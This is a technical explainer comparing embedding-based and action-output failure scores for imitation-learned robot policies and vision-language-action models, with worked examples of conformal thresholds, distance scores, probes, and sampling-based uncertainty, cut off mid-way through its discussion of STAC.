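# Embedding-based and action-output failure scores for robot policies: what the benchmark comparisons show

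## What is a robot failure score, and what do the benchmarks compare?

A failure score is a number that a monitoring program updates while a robot attempts a task. It should rise when the attempt is heading for failure. The robot is controlled by a policy, a neural network that turns camera images, the state of the robot's joints and gripper, and sometimes a written instruction into movements. Most of these policies are trained to imitate recordings of people steering a robot through the task, and they can be unreliable in situations the recordings don't cover. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies, built on a vision-language model, that follow written instructions across many tasks. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, puts their success rates as high as 80 to 90% on tasks from their training and at 30 to 60% on new ones. If the failure score triggers an alarm early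 enough, the robot can stop, back up or ask a person for help.

Researchers compute embedding-based failure scores from numbers inside the policy, such as the features it compresses camera images into, and action-output scores from the movements the policy proposes. Since 2024, several groups have tested both kinds of score on the same robot attempts, and they have not all found the same kind to be better.

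### One attempt at a pick-and-place task

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests failure scores on tasks including Square, a simulation in which a robot arm has to pick up a square nut and put it on a rod. Each attempt is called a rollout. It begins when an image encoder (a network that compresses pictures into a list of numbers) turns camera images into features. These features and the robot's state make up the observation. The policy uses the observation to generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements planned together. In Square, the observation contains 274 numbers and the action chunk contains 160.

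The arm then carries out only the first part of the chunk before the policy plans again from new pictures. In two of the five tasks in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), the policy plans 16 steps and executes 8. The second half of each chunk therefore covers the same eight steps as the first half of the next, and a monitor can check whether the two plans agree.

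The loop runs until the nut sits on the rod or time runs out, and the rollout gets a single label, success or failure. In Xu and colleagues' work, one policy failed at Square in several ways. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, stayed on the table, or ended up tilted on the rod. The label does not record when things went wrong, so some researchers add that by hand. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure time as when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or when progress stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene.

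Suppose the nut slips out halfway to the rod. The next image shows an empty gripper, so the features change. The next action chunk may also change, if the arm starts to jitter or doubles back, or it may look normal. For example, *SAFE* includes rollouts in which a VLA missed its grasp but still went on to the placing motion.

For the small single-task policies, embedding-based scores usually use the encoded observation, before the policy has planned anything. For VLAs, *SAFE* uses the features from the last layer, just before the model turns them into action tokens (discrete symbols that stand for movements) or into a continuous motion. Action-output scores start one stage later and use the action chunk itself, its overlap with the previous chunk, the spread among several chunks sampled for the same observation, or the probabilities of the action tokens.

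This report classifies each score by its input, because scores with the same name can take different inputs. Xu and colleagues fit LogpZO, a density estimate that flags unusual inputs, to observations. *SAFE* applies it to a VLA's internal embeddings, and *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits it to sequences of actions. LogpZO therefore counts as an action-output score in *ActProbe* and as an embedding-based score in the other two papers. Token probabilities come directly from the last layer, but they count as action output because they describe the action the policy is choosing. A few scores take both observations and actions, such as Xu and colleagues' version of random network distillation (a novelty detector). These scores are mixed, so a win for one of them doesn't show that either family is better.

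Scores also differ in the data they require. A success-only score needs only successful rollouts, while a failure-labelled score also needs failed ones. Failures are harder to collect, and Römer and colleagues point out that provoking them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Most probes, small networks that predict failure from the policy's internal features, are failure-labelled, whereas the variance among sampled actions needs no fitting. When a probe beats a variance score, the labels may explain part of the difference.

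### How a score becomes an alarm

The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. Nearly all of these papers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from successful rollouts kept for calibration.

The simplest version is a constant threshold. Run the policy until it has succeeded $M$ times, note the highest score each of those rollouts reached, and sort the peaks. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, with

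$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 50 successes and $\alpha$ = 10%, $k$ is 46. If a new success comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th peak is at least 46/51, or just over 90%.

With a small calibration set, this rule gives no finite threshold for strict target rates. With ten successes and $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold would have to be the eleventh smallest of ten peaks, so only an infinite threshold would meet the guarantee. Römer and colleagues had ten successes for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged their results over target rates from 10% down to 1%. Under the formula, ten successes support only the 10% target.

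A constant threshold is also blunt. Scores drift over a rollout, often starting low, and a level high enough to clear the busiest moment of a normal attempt will miss a suspicious bump near the start. The time-varying band deals with this. It splits the calibration successes into two groups. The first group gives the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time step. For every rollout in the second group, the procedure finds the largest deviation from that mean at any step, after dividing by a function $s(t)$ that lets the band be wider at some times than at others. The $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of those largest deviations is a number $q$, and the alarm level at time $t$ is

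$$\mu_t + q\,s(t).$$

Xu et al. and *SAFE* use the band, while Huang et al. set a constant threshold for their own detector because a constant is simpler to calibrate.

Both versions guarantee that the probability of a new, comparable success triggering an alarm anywhere in the rollout is at most $\alpha$. This is stronger than a limit at each step. Römer and colleagues also tried a more sensitive rule that sets the level at each step separately. Their best detector used this rule, which has no such guarantee.

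A threshold may not hold false alarms to the target rate when new rollouts differ from those used to set it. Researchers typically set a VLA monitor's threshold on seen tasks, whose rollouts they also used to fit the score, and then apply it to unseen tasks. In *SAFE*, the false-alarm rate of the paper's own probes stayed close to the target in two of five test settings and exceeded it in the other three. None of the competing scores kept to the target in all five. False alarms can also rise on a familiar task when conditions change. When Xu and colleagues started real robots from unfamiliar initial scenes but kept thresholds from the normal ones, some scores flagged nearly every successful rollout.

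Even when the guarantee on false alarms holds, it doesn't ensure that the score will catch failures. If the score were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, with alarms on about 10% of successes and about 10% of failures. Calibration uses only successful rollouts, so it can't establish how high failures will score. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore calibrate on labelled failures as well. They look for thresholds that, with high probability, keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level and catch at least a chosen share of failures before the failure time. This again requires failure data, as well as new rollouts that resemble the old ones.

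### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 100 invented rollouts of a policy that succeeds 80% of the time.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Successful rollouts | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The true positive rate is the share of failures caught, here 15/20 or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of successes that set off an alarm, here 8/80 or 10%, so the true negative rate is 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, here 82.5%. Plain accuracy is 87%, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would get 80% on that measure, because 80 of the 100 rollouts succeed, and 50% on balanced accuracy.

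Balanced accuracy does not measure how often alarms are correct. In the table, 8 of the 23 alarms are false. One of Xu and colleagues' policies succeeded in 98% of 1,000 attempts at a task called Can. On those attempts, a monitor with the same two rates as the one in the table would raise 15 correct alarms and 98 false ones, but its balanced accuracy would be the same.

ROC-AUC measures how well a score ranks failures above successes, without requiring a threshold. Each rollout gets one number, usually the highest score reached so far, and ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher number than a randomly chosen success. The 20 failures and 80 successes above form 1,600 pairs. If the failure scores higher in 1,360 of them, the ROC-AUC is 85%, compared with 50% for chance. A high value means that some threshold would separate the rollouts well, but conformal calibration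 may pick a different one.

Detection time is the point of the first alarm, usually expressed as a fraction of the maximum rollout length. Detection times from different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers treat missed failures differently. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as 1, the end of the rollout, while Römer and colleagues average over caught failures only. If the first alarms for the 15 caught failures in the table come at 0.4 on average, the detection time is 0.55 under *SAFE*'s rule and 0.40 under Römer and colleagues' rule.

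### The policies and the test suites

The single-task studies use diffusion and flow-matching policies, which both turn random noise into an action chunk. A diffusion policy removes the noise over many small steps, while a flow-matching policy follows a learned velocity field from noise to actions. Römer and colleagues use 100 steps for diffusion and 16 for flow matching. Because the starting noise is random, the same observation can yield different chunks, and scores based on sampling depend on this variation.

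Among the VLAs, OpenVLA is an open-source model that outputs one action at a time as discrete tokens. Pi-0, from Physical Intelligence, generates chunks of actions by flow matching. Pi-0-FAST also generates chunks, but as tokens in a compressed, frequency-based code. Pi-0.5 is a later model in the same line, and GR00T is Nvidia's model for humanoid and other robots. Because of these differences, some results are missing from the tables. Token scores do not apply to pi-0, which has no action tokens, and standard overlap scores do not apply to OpenVLA, whose successive outputs never overlap.

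Four simulated test suites recur:

- Robomimic supplies separate manipulation tasks, among them Square, Can, a handover between two arms and a frame assembly.
- LIBERO-10 has ten long tabletop tasks with written instructions. In *SAFE*, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its rollouts there, pi-0-FAST in 60.2% and pi-0 in 85.2%.
- SimplerEnv recreates in simulation the scenes of real-robot datasets.
- RoboCasa covers household work, from single-stage tasks to multi-stage ones such as restocking a pantry.

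Most of the papers add a real robot, with far fewer rollouts.

### The main comparisons

- **2024.** Christopher Agia and colleagues introduce STAC, which measures disagreement between successive action chunks. Later papers use it as the standard action-output baseline.
- **March 2025.** Xu and colleagues compare nine scores on single-task policies, all success-only, on four Robomimic tasks and two real two-armed tasks (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill).
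- **2025.** *SAFE* moves the contest to VLAs and unseen tasks, with 19 scores on LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv and a smaller set on 13 real-robot tasks.
- **October 2025.** Römer and colleagues test observation and action scores, alone and combined, on three simulated and two real tasks. No failure data go into the fitting.
- **May 2026.** *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares a VLA monitor with baselines based on out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs unlike the training data), repeated sampling, classifiers, token uncertainty and a vision-language model.
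- **June 2026.** Huang and colleagues pit a detector that uses only actions against embedding-based probes, in five pairings of a VLA with LIBERO-10 or RoboCasa.
- **Later in 2026.** Podolinsky and colleagues train probes on pi-0.5 and GR00T over 228 simulated and 8 real tasks, and check the alarms against hand-marked failure times.

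## How do embedding-based scores work?

Most embedding-based scores measure how unusual the policy's current feature vector is compared with vectors from earlier successful rollouts. Trained probes instead learn from labelled rollouts which vectors tend to go with failure.

The papers take this vector from different places. For single-task policies, Römer and colleagues use the output of the policy's own observation encoder, which has 64 to 512 numbers, depending on the task. Their novelty detector did significantly worse when they gave it raw images instead. They explain that the encoder was trained together with the policy, so it drops visual details that don't affect the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues use the whole observation, including the robot's state. This vector ranges from 274 numbers in Square to 6,732 in the real spill-cleaning task.

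A VLA produces many vectors at each step. OpenVLA and pi-0-FAST have one for every token they generate, and pi-0 has one for every combination of planned action and flow-matching step. *SAFE* reduces them to a single vector by taking the first, the last, the average, or the first and last joined. It picks whichever option gives the best ROC-AUC on held-out rollouts of seen tasks. In the formulas below, $e_t$ is the resulting vector at time $t$.

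### Distance to earlier successes

The Mahalanobis distance summarises all the stored successes by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In its standard form it is

$$d_{\text{Mah}}(e_t) = \sqrt{(e_t-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(e_t-\mu)} .$$

This score measures distance in units of the normal variation among successes. Suppose successes have a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.5 along another, and the two features are uncorrelated. A point 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 1, and a point 2 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 4.

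This assumes that the features of successful rollouts form one roughly elliptical cloud. A rollout passes through reaching, grasping and placing, so its features may well form several clouds with gaps between them. A point in a gap can be close to the overall mean and look ordinary, even though no successful rollout produced features there.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption by keeping every stored vector. It averages the distances to the $k$ closest ones:

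$$d_{k\text{NN}}(e_t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert e_t - e_{(j)} \rVert ,$$

where $e_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest stored vector. *SAFE* tries $k$ = 1, 5 and 10. The score works only if the stored set is dense enough for a healthy rollout to have close neighbours at every stage of the task.

The cosine version replaces the straight-line distance with

$$1 - \frac{e_t \cdot e_{(j)}}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert e_{(j)}\rVert} ,$$

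which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. That is an advantage if the direction of a feature vector carries the information and its length is mostly noise.

PCA-kmeans compresses the stored set. Principal component analysis (PCA) first keeps only the directions along which the stored features vary most. K-means clustering then groups the shortened vectors and records the centre of each group. If $P$ is the PCA projection and $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the centres, the score is

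$$d_{\text{PCA}}(e_t) = \min_{j} \lVert P(e_t) - c_j \rVert .$$

Xu et al. and Römer et al. both use 64 centres. *SAFE* tries 16, 32 and 64, after reducing the features to 32, 64 or 128 dimensions. The monitor then computes at most 64 distances. The compression can remove useful evidence, because PCA discards directions in which successes barely vary, and a failure may show up in those directions. Mahalanobis distance instead gives movement along them heavy weight, because it divides by their small variance.

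### Novelty from a trained network

Random network distillation (RND) needs two networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The predictor network $f_\theta$ trains on successful data to reproduce those outputs. The score is the remaining error,

$$s_{\text{RND}}(e_t) = \lVert f_\theta(e_t) - g(e_t) \rVert .$$

The predictor is trained to match the target on the training data, so its error should be small on similar inputs. It has not been trained to match the target on other inputs, so the error there may be larger. The method therefore assumes that the predictor is good enough to match the target on familiar inputs but doesn't generalise so well that it also matches on unfamiliar ones. To help the predictor match the target on familiar inputs, Römer and colleagues give the predictor six layers and the target four.

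Their version takes only the policy's observation embedding. The mixed version that Xu and colleagues use also squares the error.

LogpZO, which Xu and colleagues introduced, runs flow matching in the opposite direction from a policy, from data to noise. Training pairs each successful observation $O$ with a vector $Z$ of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and considers points on the straight line between them:

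$$O[s] = O + s\,(Z - O), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 .$$

A network $f_\theta$ learns to predict the direction of travel, $Z - O$, from the point $O[s]$ and the value of $s$. To score a new observation, the monitor starts at that observation and follows the predicted directions from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$. The score is the squared length of the vector $\hat Z$ where it ends up:

$$s_{\text{logpZO}} = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2 .$$

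If the observation is familiar, $\hat Z$ should look like an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. The density of that distribution is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert Z\rVert^2/2)$, so it is lower for longer vectors. In Square, where $\hat Z$ has 274 numbers, a typical draw has a squared length of about 274, with a standard deviation of about 23. An observation with a squared length of 600 would be very unusual.

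Xu and colleagues also test a score called lopO, which uses the same flow network to estimate the density of the observation itself. Computing this density requires adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. LogpZO leaves this term out, so its score is easier to compute but is not the likelihood of the observation.

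The main text of the paper describes following the flow all the way, but the appendix takes a single step, $\hat Z = O + f_\theta(O, 0)$, which changes what the score measures. At $s = 0$ the network receives only $O$, with no information about which $Z$ was paired with it. Its best prediction for $Z$ is the average, zero, so its best prediction for $Z - O$ is $-O$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give $\hat Z = 0$ for every familiar observation, rather than a typical random draw. In the one-step version, the squared length of $\hat Z$ is the network's prediction error, so logpZO works much like RND.

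All of these scores can be noisy from one step to the next. Römer and colleagues argue that policies often recover from a brief odd observation but not from several in a row, so they sum the score over a sliding window of recent steps. *SAFE* tests its distance scores both with and without a running total from the start of the rollout. Xu and colleagues use only the current score, although each observation covers the two latest time steps.

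### What changes when failures are added

A distance to successes measures unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily a failing one. This is a particular problem for VLAs, because on a new task every feature vector may be far from the stored successes, however well the robot is doing. *SAFE* therefore keeps two sets of vectors, $E_{\text{succ}}$ from successful rollouts and $E_{\text{fail}}$ from failed ones, and subtracts one distance from the other:

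$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}}) .$$

The score is high when the current vector is far from the successes and close to the failures. If a new task moves the vector away from both sets by a similar amount, the two changes roughly cancel. For RND and logpZO, *SAFE* trains one model on successes and another on failures, then subtracts their scores in the same way.

Here is an invented example with only two features. The stored successes are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the stored failures are at (4, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 1). Two further successes, at (0, 2) and (2, 0), serve to set the threshold. The robot then attempts a new task, and its feature vector is (0, 4). With Euclidean distance and $k$ = 1, the scores are:

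| Point | Distance to nearest success | Distance to nearest failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration success (0, 2) | 1 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
| Calibration success (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| New point (0, 4) | 3 | 5 | −2 |

For illustration, the threshold here is the higher of the two calibration scores, which is a crude choice. If the score is distance to successes alone, the threshold is 1 and the new point scores 3, so there is an alarm. If the score is distance to successes minus distance to failures, the threshold is −1 and the new point scores −2, so there is no alarm. The point is far from the successes but even further from the failures. If the robot is doing fine, the subtraction has prevented a false alarm.

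If we add a fourth stored failure at (0, 5), the new point is 1 unit away from it, and the difference becomes 3 − 1 = 2. The threshold is still −1, so the alarm sounds again. Only the collection of past failures has changed, not the robot or its features.

The choice of distance can also reverse the result. The new point is at cosine distance 0 from the success at (0, 1), because both vectors point straight up, so a success-only cosine score would raise no alarm. But it would also miss the failure at (4, 0), which points in the same direction as the success at (1, 0).

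The added failure at (0, 5) may have been recorded before anything went wrong, because *SAFE* puts every vector from a failed rollout into the failure set. This often does little harm, because successful rollouts of the same task pass through the same early stages. A vector from such a stage has close neighbours in both sets, so the difference is near zero. But if a task has many stored failures and very few successes, its normal early stages can look like failure.

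Subtraction also helps on new tasks only if their failures resemble the stored ones. *SAFE* checked this by plotting the features in two dimensions. For pi-0-FAST on LIBERO-10, failures from different tasks landed in the same region. In most of them, the actions became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions outside the camera's view, which would explain the similar features. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clumps, because the robot tended to freeze or shake in different places. On the real robot, the plots showed no clear separation between success and failure. The paper suggests this is because the 13 real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common. A two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in the full feature space, so the real-robot result is only weak evidence that failures don't resemble each other across tasks, but it does mean the resemblance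 can't be assumed.

### The SAFE probes

A probe replaces the fixed distance with a small network that learns which features matter. *SAFE* has two versions. SAFE-MLP uses a multi-layer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) $g$ with two layers, which looks at each time step separately. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running sum:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big) .$$

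The sum can never fall, so whatever a bad moment adds to it remains even if the robot recovers. The sum also rises a little at each step of a successful rollout, so a threshold that rises over time suits this score. For example, a rollout that adds 0.1 at each of 20 steps and then 0.9 at each of the next 5 reaches 6.5, while one that adds 0.1 at all 25 steps reaches 2.5.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if training rollout $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. The training loss is

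$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big] .$$

The loss is lowest when every step adds 1 in a failed rollout, so that $s_t = t$, and 0 in a successful one.

This loss gives early steps more weight than late ones. In a 100-step rollout, the output at step 1 is part of all 100 partial sums, while the output at step 100 is part of only one. This weighting favours early warnings. But rollouts that later fail often still look normal at the start, so the probe may also learn which tasks or starting scenes tend to go badly, rather than what a failure looks like as it happens. Consistent with this, SAFE-MLP predicted 40% of pi-0-FAST's failures on LIBERO-10 after just the first time step.

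SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network, a type of network that carries information forward from one step to the next. It reads the whole sequence of features so far and gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = \sigma\big(\text{LSTM}(e_{0:t})\big) .$$

Its loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t) \big] .$$

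(*SAFE* omits the minus sign, which is needed if training minimises this expression.) Unlike the running sum, this score can come back down when the robot recovers.

The two losses also lead to different outputs in uncertain cases. Suppose a feature vector appears equally early in failed and successful rollouts, and 60% of those rollouts fail. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals that proportion, 0.6. The SAFE-MLP loss is linear in each output, so it is lowest at one end of the output range, in this case 1. In practice, a penalty on large weights keeps both networks from fitting the training data too closely.

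Neither probe needs hand-marked failure times, because both losses apply the rollout's single label to every time step. If the nut slips out of the gripper at step 60, steps 1 to 59 still count as failure. The probe can still learn because successful rollouts contain similar early steps, so the labels conflict there, while the steps after the slip have only the failure label. To stop the more common outcome from dominating, *SAFE* weights successes and failures by the inverse of their frequency. This balances the classes overall, but if a task nearly always fails, the probe can still learn to recognise the task.

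Both networks are small, with 256 hidden units and one or two layers, to help them generalize to unseen tasks. Training one usually takes less than a minute on a single A100 GPU.

### What each score needs

Every score in this section requires access to the policy's internals, so none would work with a policy that runs on a remote server and returns only actions. But the scores need only one forward pass, because they reuse features the policy computes anyway and don't require extra action samples.

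| Score | Minimum data for fitting | What the monitor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Successes | Mean and covariance matrix |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Successes | Every stored feature vector |
| PCA-kmeans | Successes | PCA projection and cluster centres |
| RND | Successes | Target and predictor networks |
| LogpZO | Successes | Flow network |
| SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM | Successes and failures | One small network |

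The successes can come from human demonstrations or from the policy's own rollouts. Xu and colleagues fit their learned scores on the human demonstrations that trained the policy, so they need new rollouts only to set the threshold. Römer and colleagues use the same successful policy rollouts, 50 for each simulated task, for both their scores and their thresholds. They don't need the original training data, but they have to run the robot first.

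In *SAFE*, the first five scores in the table also use failures, through the subtraction, so access to failure labels can't explain any win by a SAFE probe over one of them, though it may partly explain a probe's win over an action-output score.

*SAFE* reports that its probes add less than 1 millisecond per step, under 1% of the time that pi-0 or pi-0-FAST needs to produce its actions. Xu and colleagues measured 40 milliseconds per step for logpZO on Square and 33 milliseconds on Transport, the handover between two arms. The two papers used different graphics processors and networks of very different sizes. A SAFE probe has one or two layers, while the flow network for logpZO has the same architecture as the policy and, in simulation, a quarter of its size. On the real robots, Xu and colleagues made the flow network as large as the policy network, so the simulation timings probably understate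 how long logpZO takes there.

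## How do action-output scores work?

Most action-output scores measure how uncertain a policy is about its next movement, or how much its plan changes from one moment to the next. The scores that need the least computation use only the action or chunk of actions that the robot is about to carry out. Others have the policy generate up to 256 chunks for the same observation, and a method from 2026 compares several separately trained models.

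Few of these scores need training, but many have settings to choose. *SAFE* uses ROC-AUC on labelled rollouts of seen tasks to choose the settings of every score it tests, so even its untrained scores benefit a little from failure labels.

### Token probabilities

OpenVLA and pi-0-FAST generate an action as a sequence of tokens. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability and then outputs one of them. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the token it outputs at position $i$. The entropy $H_i$ measures how widely the model spreads the probability over all the candidates $w$:

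$$H_i = -\sum_w p_i(w)\log p_i(w) .$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability. For an action of $m$ tokens, *SAFE* computes four scores:

| | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | $\max_i(-\log p_i)$ | $-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log p_i$ |
| Entropy | $\max_i H_i$ | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i H_i$ |

The negative log-probability depends only on the token the model output, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the alternatives. If the output token has a probability of 0.5, its negative log-probability is 0.69, using natural logarithms. The entropy is also 0.69 if a single alternative has the other 0.5, but it rises to 2.65 if 50 alternatives have 0.01 each.

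The maximum negative log-probability across an action's tokens picks up a single low-probability token that the average would dilute. In a seven-token action where six tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, the maximum is 2.30 and the average is 0.34. Using the maximum helps if the low-probability token controls the gripper at the moment of grasping, but it also means that one unimportant token can trigger an alarm.

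These scores need only one forward pass, but they don't account for how similar the candidate movements are. OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into bins, with one token per bin. Splitting the probability between two neighbouring bins gives the same entropy as splitting it between the bins for hard left and hard right, even though neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement.

### Scores from a single chunk

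Overlap scores compare the new plan with the unexecuted part of the old one. If each chunk has $H$ steps and the robot executes $h$ of them before planning again, the two plans share $H-h$ steps. A simple temporal consistency error is the average squared gap between the two plans:

$$\frac{1}{H-h}\sum_{i=h}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t}-a_{t+i\mid t+h}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the action that the policy planned at time $t$ for time $t+i$. *SAFE* includes a score of this kind under the name STAC-Single, a one-sample version of STAC.

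The gap can be large even when nothing is wrong. If there are two good ways to do the task, the random starting noise may lead one chunk to follow one way and the next chunk to follow the other.

For OpenVLA, $H$ and $h$ are both 1, so there is no overlap to score. *SAFE* leaves the model's STAC and STAC-Single entries blank, though token and sampling scores still apply. A monitor could compare each action with the previous one, but this would measure how smoothly the robot moves, because the two actions are meant for different moments. A robot that is working properly still has to change its action when it reaches an object and closes the gripper.

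The size of a chunk, for example the average length of its action vectors, is an even simpler score. Unusually large actions may mean that the arm is thrashing, and unusually small ones that it has frozen. The normal size depends on the stage of the task, since an arm usually moves faster while reaching than while grasping.

A score can also come from a model trained on the actions. Römer and colleagues test RND-A, which applies random network distillation to action chunks from successful rollouts, and Huang and colleagues train a detector on labelled action sequences.

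### The bend in a denoising path

Flow-matching policies allow another single-pass score. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the path along which the policy turns noise into a chunk. If only one chunk is possible for an observation, a perfectly trained policy moves every noise sample straight towards it at constant speed. If several chunks are possible, the average of the chunks still reachable shifts along the way, so the path bends.

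Their score, denoising acceleration, adds up the changes in velocity along the path and divides by the average speed. With velocities $v_0, \dots, v_{p-1}$ over the first $p$ denoising steps, it is

$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t-v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert} .$$

A straight path at constant speed scores 0. A path that takes two steps in one direction, then turns 90 degrees and takes two more at the same speed, scores 1.41. The policy already computes these velocities, so the score adds almost no computation, but the monitor needs access to the intermediate steps.

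Rao and colleagues checked the score against the spread among chunks resampled for the same observation. For pi-0.5, the rank correlation was 0.83 on an obstacle-avoidance task, 0.54 on LIBERO and 0.38 on RoboCasa. With only the first part of the path, the correlations rose to 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. These later figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the highest correlation in each setting.

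The theoretical link between bending and spread holds only on average, for small spreads and a perfectly trained policy. Even a perfect measure of spread would sometimes be wrong about failure, because spread can also arise when several actions are reasonable. For example, Rao and colleagues show pi-0.5's paths bending as the gripper reaches a mug, when it could close now or a moment later. They still report that the score matches or beats detectors that need resampling or extra training, under what they call a realistic deployment budget.

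### Many plans for the same observation

Sampling scores measure the spread directly. The policy generates $K$ chunks from the same observation, and the monitor computes how much they differ. *SAFE*'s total variance adds up the variances of all the numbers in the chunk:

$$\operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{cov}(A^1,\dots,A^K)\big) .$$

*SAFE* also computes the variance separately for translation, rotation and the gripper. The total can hide which of these matters, because a component with large values dominates it. For pi-0 on the seen tasks of LIBERO-10, the ROC-AUC was 77.20% for total variance, 77.19% for gripper variance and 49.38% (about chance) for translation variance. The near-identical figures for total and gripper variance suggest that the total was almost entirely gripper variance.

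Variance has a more basic problem when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose a robot arm has to pass an obstacle that extends 6 cm to either side of the centre line. At one step of the plan, the monitor looks at the arm's sideways position in eight sampled chunks, with negative numbers for left and positive numbers for right. Here are three invented batches:

| Batch | Sideways positions (cm) | Variance (cm²) | Binned entropy (bits) |
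|---|---|---|---|
| All left | −10, −10, −10, −10, −9, −9, −9, −9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Left or right | −10, −10, −9, −9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 90.5 | 1 |
| Spread out | −10, −8, −5, −1, 1, 5, 8, 10 | 47.5 | 2.25 |

Every plan in the left-or-right batch clears the obstacle, while half of the plans in the spread-out batch hit it. But the left-or-right batch has almost twice the variance, because its plans are all far from the average. A variance threshold high enough to accept the left-or-right batch would also accept the spread-out batch.

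The last column uses bins 4 cm wide, starting at the lowest position in the batch. The left-or-right plans fall into two of the five bins, with four plans in each, so the entropy is 1 bit. The spread-out plans fall into all five, with counts of 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, which gives 2.25 bits. The spread-out batch is therefore more uncertain by entropy.

Römer and colleagues use this idea in their action-chunk entropy (ACE) score. They divide the space of possible actions into a grid of cells. In each dimension, the width of a cell is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in the calibration rollouts. If $p_c^i$ is the share of sampled actions for step $i$ that land in cell $c$, the score is

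$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_c p_c^i\log_2 p_c^i .$$

Each step of the chunk gets its own grid, because a single grid for the whole chunk would be far too large. With four bins per dimension, a chunk of 16 two-dimensional actions would need $4^{32}$ cells, or about 18 billion billion, while a single step needs only 16. The drawback is that the score ignores how the steps fit together. If half the chunks pass on the left throughout and half on the right, the score is the same as if every chunk jumped from side to side, as long as half of them were on each side at every step.

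Römer and colleagues compute ACE from the planned positions of the robot's hand, even when the policy outputs joint velocities. They argue that uncertainty about where the hand should go matters for the task, while uncertainty about joint velocities may not. Including the hand's orientation did not improve the results. But a score based on position alone cannot measure uncertainty about when to close the gripper.

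The bin width also matters. With 10 cm bins, the left-or-right and spread-out batches would both score 1 bit. Entropy also still rises with the number of good options. Six equally likely ways to do a task, each in its own cell, would give an entropy of 2.58 bits, more than for the spread-out batch. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that if the human demonstrations vary a lot, successful rollouts can have high entropy too, which raises the threshold and may cause the monitor to miss failures.

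*SAFE* tests cluster entropy, a similar score that needs no grid. It groups similar chunks and computes the entropy of the group labels. Each chunk starts in its own group, and the two groups whose union adds the least variance are merged repeatedly until the remaining groups are farther apart than a set distance. This distance plays the same role as the bin width in ACE. With ten chunks, the entropy is 0 if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of five, and 3.32 bits if they all stay separate. Because cluster entropy compares whole chunks, it can distinguish a plan that stays on one side from a plan that jumps between sides.

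### STAC and the moment of commitment

STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) combines sampling with the overlap between successive plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives the example of an obstacle that a policy may plan to pass on the left or the right. Either plan is fine, but repeatedly switching between them suggests a problem. Comparing one plan with the next can't separate these cases, because two plans can differ by chance. STAC therefore compares a batch of old plans with a batch of new ones.

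The comparison needs a distance between two probability distributions. An exact calculation is difficult for a diffusion policy, because it would have to account for all the intermediate denoising steps, so STAC estimates the distance from samples. One option, which *SAFE* also uses, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $x_1,\dots,x_B$ be the overlapping parts of the old chunks and $y_1,\dots,y_B$ those of the new ones. In its standard form,

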